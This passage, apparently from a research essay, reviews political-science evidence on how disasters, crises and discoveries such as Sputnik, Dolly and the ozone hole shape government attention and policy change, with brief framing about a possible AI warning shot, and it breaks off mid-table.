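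Baumgartner and colleagues add that their argument doesn't depend on normally distributed inputs, because the institutions they compare within a country all face the same problems. This would be more convincing if the data were more comparable. The American budget figures measure dollars in 62 narrow categories, while the hearing figures count events in 19 broad ones. Some of the gap between budgets and hearings may come from this difference in measurement rather than from friction.

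A better comparison keeps the institution the same and varies the friction. *Measuring the stasis* does this by examining the federal budget and public laws as the parties in Congress moved further apart. Periods of stability grew longer and punctuations became less frequent. Penn State's summary of the research, *Political polarization may slow legislation, make higher-stakes laws likelier*, reports that Congress passed fewer bills, but those it passed were larger and changed policy more.

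These results fit the friction explanation well, but other things changed besides polarisation. Lewallen (2024), in *The decline of incrementalism in U.S. lawmaking*, points to reforms in the 1990s that made it easier for the majority party's leaders to enact their agenda. Fewer and larger laws might partly reflect these leaders' greater control.

### What caused a jump, and when will the next one come?

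A histogram of the 3,106 budget changes doesn't show when each one happened, and it would look the same if their order were shuffled. It therefore can't show what happened before a jump, let alone which event caused it.

The biggest changes in a government's priorities don't always follow an election. Peter John and Will Jennings examined the 27 largest shifts in the Queen's Speech, in which British governments announce their plans for the year, and found that only six came in the first year of a new government.

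Some jumps may also have little to do with attention. Workman and Thomas found extreme changes in West Virginia's poorest counties, which usually have too little money to change anything but occasionally receive a state or federal grant. *The shape of the budget*, Cavalieri's recent study of European public spending between 1995 and 2022, describes extreme shifts as triggered by crises. Many of them may well be, but friction, irregular funding and, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, imitation among politicians can produce the same heavy tails as crises.

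A long budget record shows roughly how often large changes have happened, but analysts can't use it to predict whether one will happen next year, or in which programme. Jones and colleagues compare policy changes to earthquakes, whose sizes follow a regular pattern although nobody can predict a particular one.

### Change that builds up over years

The histogram also hides gradual growth, because it doesn't show the years in order. American spending on Medicare, the health programme for older people, grew from $19 billion in 1967 to almost $500 billion in 2014, adjusted for inflation, mostly through fairly steady increases. Many of those increases would look unimportant on a chart of annual changes.

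Segal and Baumgartner (2024), in *How budgets change*, looked for trends in 60 categories of the federal budget from 1947 to 2014. They defined a trend as at least four years of movement in the same direction, ignoring a one-year reversal if the next year more than made up for it. Almost 65 per cent of the 3,699 annual changes belonged to a trend. In the median growing trend, a category's budget more than doubled.

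Critics of punctuated equilibrium have long argued that it overlooks small changes that add up to large ones. Benjamin Cashore and Michael Howlett studied forestry in the Pacific Northwest, where a series of modest responses to pressure to protect endangered species eventually transformed logging practices. If governments can keep up with a problem this way, they don't build up the backlog that the friction model requires for a sudden jump.

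Segal and Baumgartner reply that trends are no smoother than other changes. The L-kurtosis of annual changes was 0.58 inside trends and 0.57 outside them, and it did not fall steadily as trends got longer. This suggests that trends and jumps often occur together. We can't conclude that most trends contain a jump, because the test pools many programmes, and a few volatile ones could supply the extreme changes while the rest grew smoothly.

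They also identified six "super-trends" that accounted for half the growth in their trending categories, measured by adding up percentage increases. This measure gives more weight to programmes that started very small. Spending on housing assistance, for example, rose from $326 million in 1954 to about $147 billion in 1975, and most of the increase came in the last two years. All six super-trends included at least one very large annual jump.

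Large jumps don't always last, either. A study of more than 1,000 Texas school districts by Carla Flink and Scott Robinson found that a significant number of budget punctuations were immediately followed by a change in the opposite direction. A jump that disappears the next year adds two extreme values to the histogram but leaves policy roughly where it was. Ten years of 7 per cent growth almost double a budget without adding any extreme values.

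## How often do disasters change policy, and how long does attention last?

Most of the disasters in books on agenda setting led to a law or a new programme, which is a large part of why people still write about them. Few people remember the oil spills that Congress did nothing about. Because of this selection bias, anyone who learns only the famous cases will overestimate how often disasters change policy.

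Nuclear accidents show that one disaster can be a misleading guide to how governments will respond to another. The Option Space, an online newsletter, reviews past crises to judge whether a warning shot from AI would lead to international agreements. The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 spread fallout across Europe, and within five months governments had agreed on two binding conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating but led only to a non-binding action plan.

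### Do worse disasters lead to better protection?

Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) examined whether countries that had suffered more disasters, or worse ones, went on to improve their policies for reducing disaster risk. Their study, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*, covered 85 countries over eight years and is the broadest to include countries where policy did not change.

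Their measure of policy came from a United Nations agreement of 2005, the Hyogo Framework for Action. Governments that took part scored their own progress on 22 activities, from 1 for a minor achievement to 5 for a comprehensive one. The activities included legislation, emergency plans and early-warning systems. For each country, the researchers calculated:

*policy change = average score in 2011–2015 − average score in 2007–2011*

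They then divided each country's number of disasters, deaths, people affected and economic losses between 2007 and 2011 by that country's long-term average for each measure. A result above 1 meant that the period had been worse than usual for that country. The dataset contains 10,976 disasters going back to 1970, but most of them serve only to establish these averages.

Of the 85 countries, 63 reported progress. But countries with unusually frequent or severe disasters did no better than the rest, and if anything slightly worse. This held for different kinds of disaster and for rich and poor countries. It also held after adjusting for starting scores, and with long-term averages taken over 10, 20, 30 or 40 years.

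Countries varied a lot. Chile and Japan had both suffered severe earthquakes, and their economic losses were 5.5 and 3.4 times their long-term averages, respectively. Chile's policy score rose by 0.85, the second-largest increase of any country, while Japan's did not change. In *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected*, Uppsala University's press release on the study, Nohrstedt points out that Fukushima did change Japan's energy policy. A disaster can have a large effect in a field the researchers did not measure.

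Governments also scored their own work. Nohrstedt and colleagues think they had little reason to exaggerate their scores, because no funding or penalties depended on them, but officials in different countries may have interpreted the scale differently.

I would worry more about the timing if the aim is to test focusing events. If a government reformed its policies within a year of an earthquake in 2008, the reform would raise its score for 2007–2011. That score is the baseline, so the measured change would be smaller. The study is therefore better at detecting slow reforms than the quick ones that focusing events are supposed to produce. It also compares countries rather than individual disasters, so it can't be used to estimate what share of disasters led to a reform. Still, its results make it hard to believe that disasters generally push governments towards prevention over several years.

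*Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) matched 673 disasters with 3,604 protective measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019. Nearly half of the measures dealt with a type of disaster that had recently struck the city's region. Cities might have taken these measures anyway, since a city on a flood plain has reason to build flood defences whether or not it has just had a flood. Once the researchers accounted for city size, political stability and similar factors, disasters explained little of the difference between cities.

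The number of deaths had no consistent effect. Larger economic losses led to more measures, but only in countries with stable politics and a tradition of appointing officials on merit. Nohrstedt and colleagues suggest that costly disasters mobilise powerful businesses, while victims' groups have fewer resources. They also admit that rich countries both lose more money in disasters and have more capable governments, which makes it hard to tell whether the losses or the governments' capability explains the result.

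Only recent disasters affected the cities' policies. Cities with more frequent disasters took fewer measures against other kinds of hazard, perhaps because they focused on the kind they had already experienced. However, the data don't show when each city first adopted a measure, so some measures may be older than the disasters they appear to follow.

Elections may help explain why disasters do so little to promote prevention. American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, according to a study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2021). The study estimates that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage, almost four times the Multihazard Mitigation Council's estimate. Even by the Council's estimate, preparedness is a better investment than the relief spending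 voters reward.

### What happens when other news gets in the way

In May 1999 a storm in India killed a reported 278 people. On the same day a student shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. American network news covered the shooting at length and ignored the storm, whose victims received no relief from the US government. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, a similar storm had killed 250 people in India. The networks covered that storm, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which made its victims eligible for relief.

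Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) tell this story in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* to introduce their study of whether news coverage itself affects relief. The study covers 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. The worst disasters attract both journalists and aid, so simply comparing disasters that were on the news with those that weren't can't isolate the effect of coverage. They needed something that changed the coverage of a disaster but had nothing to do with how bad it was.

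They used two measures of competing news. One was whether the disaster happened around the time of the Olympic Games. The other, which they called news pressure, was the number of minutes a typical evening broadcast gave to its top three stories. On the day a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder, those stories took up 16 and a half minutes of a half-hour programme.

When the top three stories took up 2.4 more minutes, a disaster was 4 percentage points less likely to appear on the news and 3 points less likely to receive relief. During the Olympics, it was about 5 points less likely to appear on the news and about 6 points less likely to receive relief. These effects are sizeable, since the networks covered only about one disaster in ten and the government gave relief to about one in five.

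News coverage mattered most for borderline disasters, those that made the news only when little else was happening. For these, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that coverage raised the chance of relief by about 68 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. Across all disasters, the average effect was probably no more than 16 points. The government would have helped after the largest disasters anyway, and coverage would have made little difference to many of the smallest.

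The Olympic result is slightly too strong. If the Games reduced relief only by reducing coverage, the estimate based on the Olympics alone would mean that coverage raises the chance of relief by 110 percentage points, which is impossible. This may be due to chance, or the Games may also have distracted officials directly. To test for distraction, the researchers left out the four most politically contentious Games and, separately, the busiest third of news periods in each year. The results were about as strong, so I think the basic finding is sound even if the exact size is uncertain.

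Television also favoured some kinds of disaster over others. By their estimate, a drought had to kill 40,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption that killed one. This fits Birkland's emphasis on suddenness, since droughts develop more slowly than eruptions, although eruptions also make better pictures.

But relief is an easy decision. An ambassador could declare a disaster without asking Congress, and for nearly all of this period the declaration initially released no more than $25,000. News coverage may have much less influence on decisions that need a majority in both chambers of Congress.

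### Mass shootings produce bills more easily than laws

*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) used about 25 years of gun legislation to compare American states that had just had a mass shooting with states that hadn't. A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in the state over the following year by 15 per cent. The increase was larger when the shooting got more media coverage.

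Any legislator can introduce a bill, but passing one takes a majority, and the results for enacted laws were quite different. In states where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of new laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a shooting. Where Democrats were in control, there was no significant effect on the number of laws loosening or tightening restrictions. Connecticut's Democratic legislature did pass a strict gun law after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, but such laws were not common enough to show up clearly in the averages.

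A mass shooting puts guns on the agenda, but the party in power decides what to do about them. A legislature may even move further from what the victims' families ask for. Republican legislators could argue, for example, that armed teachers or bystanders would have stopped the gunman.

Chen and Kappelman (2025), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, looked at whether individual politicians change their minds. They gave 14,585 state legislators a yearly score based on their votes on gun bills between 2011 and 2022. An advocacy group, the Giffords Law Center, had already classified the bills as restrictive, neutral or permissive. The scores satisfy:

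*log-odds that legislator A supports gun control more than legislator B = A's score − B's score*

They then compared legislators who had a mass shooting in their district with legislators who didn't, before and after the shooting. Across 53 shootings, the average effect was close to zero. With 95 per cent confidence, the results rule out an effect larger than about a fifth of the standard deviation between legislators.

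Interviews with five California legislators help explain this. A Democrat said that advocates who don't act after a tragedy have "lost an opportunity for public attention to be focused for long enough". A Republican claimed to have been told by party leaders that each tweet about gun control would cost the party $1 million in the next election. Chen and Kappelman could not confirm the threat, but found that the legislator posted nothing about gun proposals for 181 days after the shooting.

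This result is compatible with the increase in loosening laws. More laws can pass without legislators changing their opinions if party leaders bring forward more bills that the majority already supports. But the study can detect only the extra effect of a shooting in a legislator's own district, so if Sandy Hook had moved legislators everywhere by the same amount, the effect would not have shown up in the comparison. The study also includes only 90 affected legislators.

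Public opinion splits in a similar way. Frey and Kirk, in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Attitudes toward Gun Restrictions*, used American surveys from 1987 to 2018 and found that mass shootings generally increased support for stricter gun permits only among Democrats. School shootings also increased support among Republicans. Politicians who hear mainly from their own voters may therefore conclude, often correctly, that those voters haven't changed their minds.

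### How quickly people lose interest

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which public interest in a problem typically rises and falls. At first, specialists may be worried about the problem, but the public isn't interested. Then an event causes "alarmed discovery", along with confidence that somebody can solve the problem. Next, people realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from whatever is causing the problem. They become discouraged, frightened or bored, and interest declines. After that, the problem gets only occasional attention for a long period, though the agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually survive.

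Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle. He thought a problem was most likely to do so when only a minority suffered from it, when solving it would disturb arrangements that benefited many people or a powerful few, and when it wasn't exciting enough to hold an audience.

Downs relied on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) points out that he also left open the important question of whether the government acts before or after people realise the costs. If it acts before, the public's disappointment comes too late to prevent a new agency, which then has staff, a budget and clients who will defend it.

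They looked for the cycle in 2,071 changes to the organisation of the American federal government between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation, replacement or abolition of an agency. Almost every policy area had a clear peak. Two-thirds of all changes in environmental organisations, for example, came in the 1970s. Attention fell after a peak, but not to its earlier level. In five areas they examined on both sides of a peak, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it.

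This finding is weaker than it looks. Peters and Hogwood leave housing, which peaked in the 1940s, out of the comparison, and by their figures its average activity was slightly lower in later decades than in the 1930s. Reorganising an agency is also a rather indirect sign of attention. Still, the survival of agencies gives campaigners a good reason to seek a permanent institution after a crisis, not just a one-off payment.

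Decades are far too coarse to show how quickly people stop paying attention. Internet searches and news coverage give a better idea:

- The biggest news stories of 2018 held the public's attention for an average of seven days, according to PRSA's account of a study of Google searches by Axios and the design firm Schema.
- Of the foreign disasters that reached American network news in Eisensee and Strömberg's data, 85 per cent were on it for only one day.
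- After a white supremacist attacked a Sikh temple in Wisconsin in 2012, related searches returned to normal within a month, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law.
- *Media agenda setting and online search traffic*, a Google research paper, found that searches fell faster for serious news than for entertainment and other soft news.

These figures probably exaggerate how quickly people stop caring, because people search for an event to find out what happened and may stay worried long after they know. But the figures are a reasonable guide to how long politicians can expect the public to follow a story closely.

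Attention also lasts longer when someone works to keep it going. The school shootings in Parkland, Florida, in 2018 and Uvalde, Texas, in 2022 both caused a surge of interest. *Uvalde tragedy captures America's fleeting attention* (Axios, 2022) reports that people kept sharing and commenting on articles for much longer after Parkland, where surviving students became prominent campaigners for gun control, than after Uvalde. Publicity also affects the initial response. *Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans' engagement with gun policy* (Reny, Newman and colleagues, 2024) found that well-publicised shootings led to more searches, petitions and political donations, while shootings with little publicity had almost no effect.

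### How long does it take to pass a law?

If close public attention lasts for a week or a month, few laws can pass before it fades. The table lists five American laws that followed four events, with the time from each event to the president's signature.

| Event | Law | Signed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | Emergency Economic Stabilization Act (the bank rescue) | 3 October 2008 | 18 |
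| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Patriot Act | 26 October 2001 | 45 |
| Exxon Valdez spill, 24 March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act | 18 August 1990 | 512 |
| Lehman Brothers bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act (financial regulation) | 21 July 2010 | 674 |
| Bhopal gas leak, 3 December 1984 | Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act | 17 October 1986 | 683 |

All four events led to at least one law, so the table can't show how often disasters lead to laws. Some of these laws took weeks, and others took well over a year.

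Kingdon's theory suggests that the laws that passed quickly did so because somebody had already drafted them. That is partly true of the bank rescue. In April 2008, Treasury officials wrote a ten-page contingency plan, "Break the Glass", for buying bad mortgage assets from banks. On 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a proposal of only three pages, asking for $700 billion. The House of Representatives rejected a longer version on 29 September, share prices plunged, and the House approved a revised bill four days later.

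The Patriot Act fits the theory better. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the Clinton administration asked for wider wiretapping powers, but Congress refused to include most of them in its 1996 terrorism law. Similar powers reappeared in the Patriot Act, which would have been much harder to write from scratch in six weeks.

But the oil bill had been waiting longer than either, and it still took 512 days. The chemical law, which made companies tell the public about hazardous chemicals at their plants, took longer than any other law in the table, even though it also had a model in New Jersey's 1983 right-to-know law. Bhopal was in India, but in August 1985 a West Virginia plant owned by the same company, Union Carbide, had its own leak, which reminded Congress that the danger wasn't only foreign. Congress eventually attached the measure to a bill it had to deal with anyway, which renewed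 the Superfund programme for cleaning up toxic waste.

A ready draft therefore seems to help but is not enough. In September 2001 and September 2008, political leaders believed that something worse might happen within days. After the Exxon Valdez spill, nobody expected comparable harm if Congress waited until after the summer. The quick laws also gave the executive powers or money and left it to settle the details, whereas the oil and financial laws had to divide costs among industries that could resist. With only five laws to compare, these explanations are only plausible.

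International agreements may depend even more on preparation. The Option Space attributes the speed of the Chernobyl conventions largely to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had experts, experience drafting treaties and the Soviet Union as a member. If governments had first needed to create such a body, the conventions would probably have taken years.

Campaigners can prepare for the next event. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected better-organised supporters of gun control, unlike earlier campaigners, to be "ready to promote specific policies" whenever guns were in the news.

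### When governments do too much

Politicians who act while people are frightened may choose badly. Nohrstedt and colleagues mention the pressure to "do something" after a disaster, which can lead to hasty, disproportionate responses. The political scientist Moshe Maor defines *policy overreaction* as a policy whose costs to society, real or perceived, exceed its benefits. He calls an overreaction a *policy bubble* if feedback keeps reinforcing it for a long time.

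Jones, Thomas and Wolfe (2014), in *Policy Bubbles*, apply a similar idea to governments that keep investing in one policy instrument beyond its value in solving the problem. Their main example is American crime policy. Federal involvement jumped in the late 1960s, when crime was rising, but the prison population kept growing for well over a decade after crime began to fall in the early 1990s. By then, employees, contractors and politicians depended on prisons, and candidates did not want to look soft on crime.

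It is hard to prove that a government has overreacted. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, tried to do so for American spending on homeland security, which was about $75 billion a year higher than in 2001. They calculated that the increase would be justified only if it prevented 1,667 attacks a year on the scale of the failed Times Square car bombing of 2010. That is more than four a day, far more than terrorists were attempting. However, preventing a much smaller number of attacks like those of September 2001 would also justify the increase, and nobody knows how many of those it prevented. Supporters can therefore credit the policy for years without an attack, while critics cite the same years as evidence that the threat was exaggerated.

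The legal scholar Roberta Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012) that Congress should be wary of writing financial laws in a crisis, when it knows least about what went wrong. She recommends that such laws expire after a few years unless Congress votes to keep them. John Coffee replies in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that a crisis is the only time when ordinary investors have enough influence to overcome the financial industry. He argues that if Congress waited for calm, the industry would get its way, and that an expiry date would give the industry a second chance when the public was no longer watching.

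Their disagreement depends largely on how likely a better law is later. Suppose that *H* is the net benefit of a hasty law, *C* is the net benefit of a careful one, and *q* is the chance that the careful law passes if Congress waits. Haste is then the better choice when:

*H > q × C*

If the hasty law is worth 60 and the careful one 100, Congress should act at once unless it has more than a 60 per cent chance of passing the careful law later. Any damage done while waiting strengthens the case for acting at once. But if the hasty law does more harm than good, doing nothing is better than passing it.

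The studies of attention suggest that *q* is often low, but it isn't zero. Congress passed the oil law and Dodd-Frank long after most people had stopped following the events closely. But in a bank panic, a careful law two years later would be nearly worthless. The bank rescue of 2008 was clumsy, and within two weeks the Treasury had decided to put money directly into banks instead of first buying their bad assets. The Congressional Budget Office later estimated the rescue's net cost at about $31 billion, a small part of the $700 billion Congress had authorised. That is a fairly good result for 18 days' work, if the rescue helped stop the panic, as most economists think it did.

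Expiry dates are a compromise that lets Congress act quickly and correct its mistakes later, but the Patriot Act shows that this doesn't always work. Congress set 16 of the act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and extended the other two. The government used one of those two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress renewed that provision several times and didn't end the bulk collection until June 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents about it to the press.

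## Can a problem capture attention without a disaster?

The bankruptcy, attacks, oil spill and gas leak that led to those American laws each happened on a particular day and did obvious damage. Many other problems get worse over years, or begin as a discovery or invention that harms nobody at first. An AI acceleration could follow either pattern.

### Creeping crises

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines a *creeping crisis* as a threat to important values or life-sustaining systems. The threat develops over time and space, smaller incidents foreshadow it, attention to it rises and falls, and the authorities do too little about it.

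In both the United States and the Netherlands, a slow problem became urgent only after one person's death. Many Americans were dying of AIDS in the early 1980s, but the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. In the Netherlands, experts warned about organised crime for years before politicians called for a broad response in September 2019, the day after a lawyer in a gang case was murdered outside his Amsterdam home.

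In *Understanding the Creeping Crisis*, a book of case studies, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2021) argue that the smaller incidents often make the larger threat easier to miss, because officials deal with the incident and then move on. After a near miss at a busy airport, for example, investigators may correct the controller's mistake without asking whether too many planes use the airport. Scientists also hedge their predictions, which gives politicians a reason to wait, and often no agency is clearly responsible. A society may also depend on whatever causes the threat. Gas extraction in the Dutch province of Groningen caused damaging earthquakes, but the government earned a lot of money from the gas and was slow to recognise the problem.

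In the book's chapter on antimicrobial resistance, Alina Engström describes a warning that has not led to enough action. Bacteria evolve to survive antibiotics, and heavier use of the drugs speeds this up. Researchers discovered no new classes of antibacterial drug between 1987 and 2011. Engström cites estimates that resistance causes 700,000 deaths a year and could cause 10 million a year by 2050. In 2014 the British prime minister, David Cameron, warned of a return to "the dark ages of medicine" and commissioned a review to propose international action. The World Health Organization calls the problem a global crisis, but Engström finds that most countries have not made it a priority.

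The campaign against antibiotic resistance has experts, alarming statistics and powerful sponsors. But the victims of resistance are scattered across many hospitals and countries, and many outbreaks never become public. Restricting antibiotics would also immediately burden patients and farmers, including poor people who rely on cheap medicine.

The idea of a creeping crisis is weak as a theory because its definition includes neglect, so a slow threat that a government handled well would not qualify. Cases of creeping crises can help explain how governments neglect slow threats, but not how often they do.

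### A crisis that lasts for months or years

COVID-19 began as a creeping crisis and then dominated the agenda. DeLeo and colleagues compared it with Birkland's criteria for a focusing event and found that it clearly met only the harm criterion. COVID-19 was rare but not sudden, it affected the whole world, and officials knew of it before most of the public. American health agencies were activating emergency procedures in the first week of January 2020, but widespread news coverage began only in February and March.

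To measure its effect on attention, they counted mentions of emerging diseases in the Congressional Record and the New York Times in each quarter from 1995 to 2020. They used a type of regression that can be written as:

*log(expected mentions) = a + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …*

Each *z* is the number of cases of one disease, measured in standard deviations, and each *b* is that disease's effect. An increase of one standard deviation multiplies the expected number of mentions by *e<sup>b</sup>*. For COVID-19 in the Congressional Record, *b* was 0.706, so an increase of one standard deviation, about 1.7 million cases, roughly doubled the expected mentions. For bird flu, *b* was 0.318, so an increase of one standard deviation, about eight human cases, raised them by 37 per cent. DeLeo and colleagues report increases of about 70 and 32 per cent because they read the coefficients directly as percentages,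 which understates the effect of COVID-19.

Eight cases of bird flu were not a national emergency, but members of Congress were presumably worried about what the virus might become. Attention can therefore depend on expected harm as well as harm already done.

DeLeo and colleagues propose treating indicators and focusing events as two ends of a continuum. They classify crises by how quickly cases build up and how long the effects last:

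| | Effects last weeks or a few months | Effects last many months or years |
|---|---|---|
| Cases build up gradually | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s: little American attention | Bird flu in the 2000s: time to prepare |
| Cases build up rapidly | SARS in 2003, and most natural disasters: intense but brief attention | COVID-19: long attention and several policy windows |

They also suggest that the public paid more attention to milestones, such as 100,000 deaths, than to daily counts. In this way, a steadily rising indicator can produce a series of small events.

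Sustained attention to COVID-19 led to little prevention, at least at first. The eleven laws Congress passed between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package, dealt with the pandemic's immediate effects and did not try to prevent another. DeLeo and colleagues expected broader reforms once the emergency had passed. Internationally, those reforms have been weak. Chatham House, a London think tank, concludes that the pandemic produced little or no lasting international machinery for similar threats. It blames disputes over the origin of the virus, distrust of experts, competition for vaccines and a World Health Organization with no power to enforce its advice. Countries later adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but important parts of it are non-binding.

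### When people stop reacting

People may also lose interest in a problem that produces many small events. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* examines whether disasters, and the stories campaigners tell about them, attract less attention than they used to. The study used a year of Google search data for each of 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. Public interest was significantly lower during the pandemic and did not recover afterwards.

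The study attributes this decline to a flood of information, misinformation and political polarisation. Repetition is another plausible cause, because people who have heard many similar warnings may assume that the next one contains nothing new. But comparing hurricanes before and after 2020 can't separate these explanations, and six storms per period is a small sample, especially as some storms do much more damage than others.

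Repetition doesn't always reduce attention, as the plane crashes in Kingdon's interviews showed. A second or third event may persuade people that a problem is real, but by the twentieth, such events may seem normal. Nobody has established when repetition starts to reduce attention, and it probably depends on how severe the events are.

### Acting before the event

Governments sometimes act early. DeLeo's *Anticipatory Policymaking* studies American policy on nanotechnology, pandemic influenza and climate change, where much of the concern was about future harm. Murphy, in *Getting Ready for Disaster*, sees indicators as the most promising substitute for a focusing event, which comes too late to prevent the first harm.

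Bird flu is the clearest example. The virus caused small outbreaks in Southeast Asia from 2004 to 2007 but never infected more than 120 people in a year. DeLeo (2017), in *Data Matters…Sometimes*, argues that this slow accumulation of cases gave policy entrepreneurs time to develop proposals and gather votes. In December 2005 Congress protected makers of pandemic vaccines from lawsuits, and a year later it reorganised federal preparations for health emergencies.

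DeLeo contrasts this with swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, when cases multiplied within months. Both got attention immediately, but officials were too busy managing the outbreaks to write many new laws. Discover Society's *Information Matters…Sometimes* (2017), a longer version of the same argument, limits this claim to the national level. He concludes that governments often ignore indicators that worsen slowly, but are more likely to make substantial changes when those indicators do reach the agenda.

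This pattern rests on a handful of diseases, and the evidence on Ebola is inconsistent. DeLeo, Birkland and others wrote in 2021 that earlier research had found fairly robust policy change in Congress after both bird flu and Ebola. Bird flu also had advantages in getting attention that most slow problems lack. People knew that the 1918 influenza pandemic had killed tens of millions, and Hurricane Katrina had embarrassed the federal government in August 2005, just before Congress acted. The case counts may have worked partly because they reminded officials of the 1918 pandemic while those officials were still being blamed for Katrina.

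An indicator also needs political actors to put it on the agenda, according to *The policy agenda effects of problem indicators*, a study of seven countries.

Action taken before a disaster is hard to defend, because successful prevention looks much like a false alarm. Bird flu never became a human pandemic, so nobody could test whether the preparations would have worked, and politicians who had funded them could not point to any lives saved.

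### Discoveries and achievements

A technical achievement at least happens on a particular day. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* describes research by Amber Boydstun and colleagues on why some stories dominate the news for a week or more. They compared pairs of similar events, only one of which had set off a media storm, and found that a storm needs a dramatic event or discovery, a political and cultural setting that makes it meaningful, and enough room in the news.

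Sputnik, Dolly the sheep and the ozone hole can be examined in much the same way, because each followed a similar development that drew a weaker response.

### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, an 84-kilogram metal sphere that did little except transmit a radio signal. Specialists had expected something like it because both superpowers had announced plans to launch satellites. Five days later, President Eisenhower said the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota".

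In late August the Soviet Union had announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile. The test was more important militarily than Sputnik, but many Americans doubted the claim and the reaction was fairly mild. Sputnik went up on a version of the same rocket, and amateur radio operators could confirm it was in orbit by listening to its signal. A country that could put a satellite into orbit might soon be able to drop a nuclear warhead on an American city, so even people with no interest in space had reason to feel threatened.

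The subject stayed in the news in November, when the Soviet Union launched a much heavier satellite carrying a dog, and in December, when the first American attempt exploded on the launch pad. By then Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had begun hearings on American missile and satellite programmes.

Congress could build on existing institutions and proposals. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, founded in 1915, already had laboratories and thousands of staff, and became the core of the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA). Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA on 29 July 1958. On 2 September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion over four years for uses including student loans and teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages.

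Supporters of federal aid to education had tried for years to pass a broad bill, but disputes over racial segregation and religious schools had helped to block it. Sputnik allowed them to present education as a matter of national defence and so attach an old proposal to a new problem, as in Kingdon's example of mass transit.

### Dolly the sheep

On 23 February 1997 the Observer, a British newspaper, reported that scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. Dolly was already seven months old, but most politicians learned of her when the public did.

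The same laboratory had announced two cloned sheep, Megan and Morag, a year earlier, but the political response was much smaller. It had made them from embryo cells, whereas Dolly was a genetic copy of an adult animal. Dolly's case made it easy to imagine copying a living person, an idea already familiar from fiction. Newspapers could also print a photograph of her.

The cloning of Dolly the sheep put nobody in danger, but it threatened widely held beliefs about identity, parenthood and the proper limits of science, as religious leaders and ethicists quickly pointed out. The day after the report, President Clinton asked his bioethics commission to study the issue within 90 days. On 4 March he barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private researchers to observe a voluntary moratorium.

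This was an easy decision because the president could make it alone, it cost almost nothing, and few scientists wanted to clone a person. He was also extending existing restrictions on federal funding for research on human embryos.

A law covering private research was much harder to pass. The commission recommended one in June 1997, and the House of Representatives passed bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither. Most members opposed cloning a baby, but they disagreed about whether to allow scientists to clone embryos for medical research. The friction theory would predict this difference between a presidential order and a law.

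### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, were damaging the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, so the warning had some effect. But according to The Option Space, the chemical industry lobbied successfully against regulation for ten years.

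In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their research station had fallen by roughly 40 per cent since the mid-1970s. They had measured a loss that had already happened, whereas the 1974 paper had predicted one. The word "hole" and NASA's coloured satellite maps made an invisible gas easy to picture. The danger also crossed borders and was personal, because more ultraviolet radiation means more skin cancer.

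Much of the solution was in place. In March 1985, two months before the discovery was published, governments had signed a convention on protecting the ozone layer under the United Nations Environment Programme. The convention set no limits on CFCs, but it gave negotiators a forum for agreeing on them. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986. The Option Space says DuPont had already developed profitable alternatives. This is slightly overstated, because the company then expected substitutes to take about another five years. The Reagan administration, which generally disliked regulation, supported a strong treaty.

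Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments turned this into a phase-out. The world has since cut ozone-depleting substances by 98 per cent from 1990 levels.

It is not clear how much of this was due to the hole. Scientists had not yet proved what caused the hole when the negotiations ended, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators had left it out of their discussions for that reason. It may still have affected the politicians and voters whom the negotiators represented.

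### What the three cases have in common

The table shows how long each decision took after the public announcement.

| Achievement or discovery | Decision | Days |
|---|---|---|
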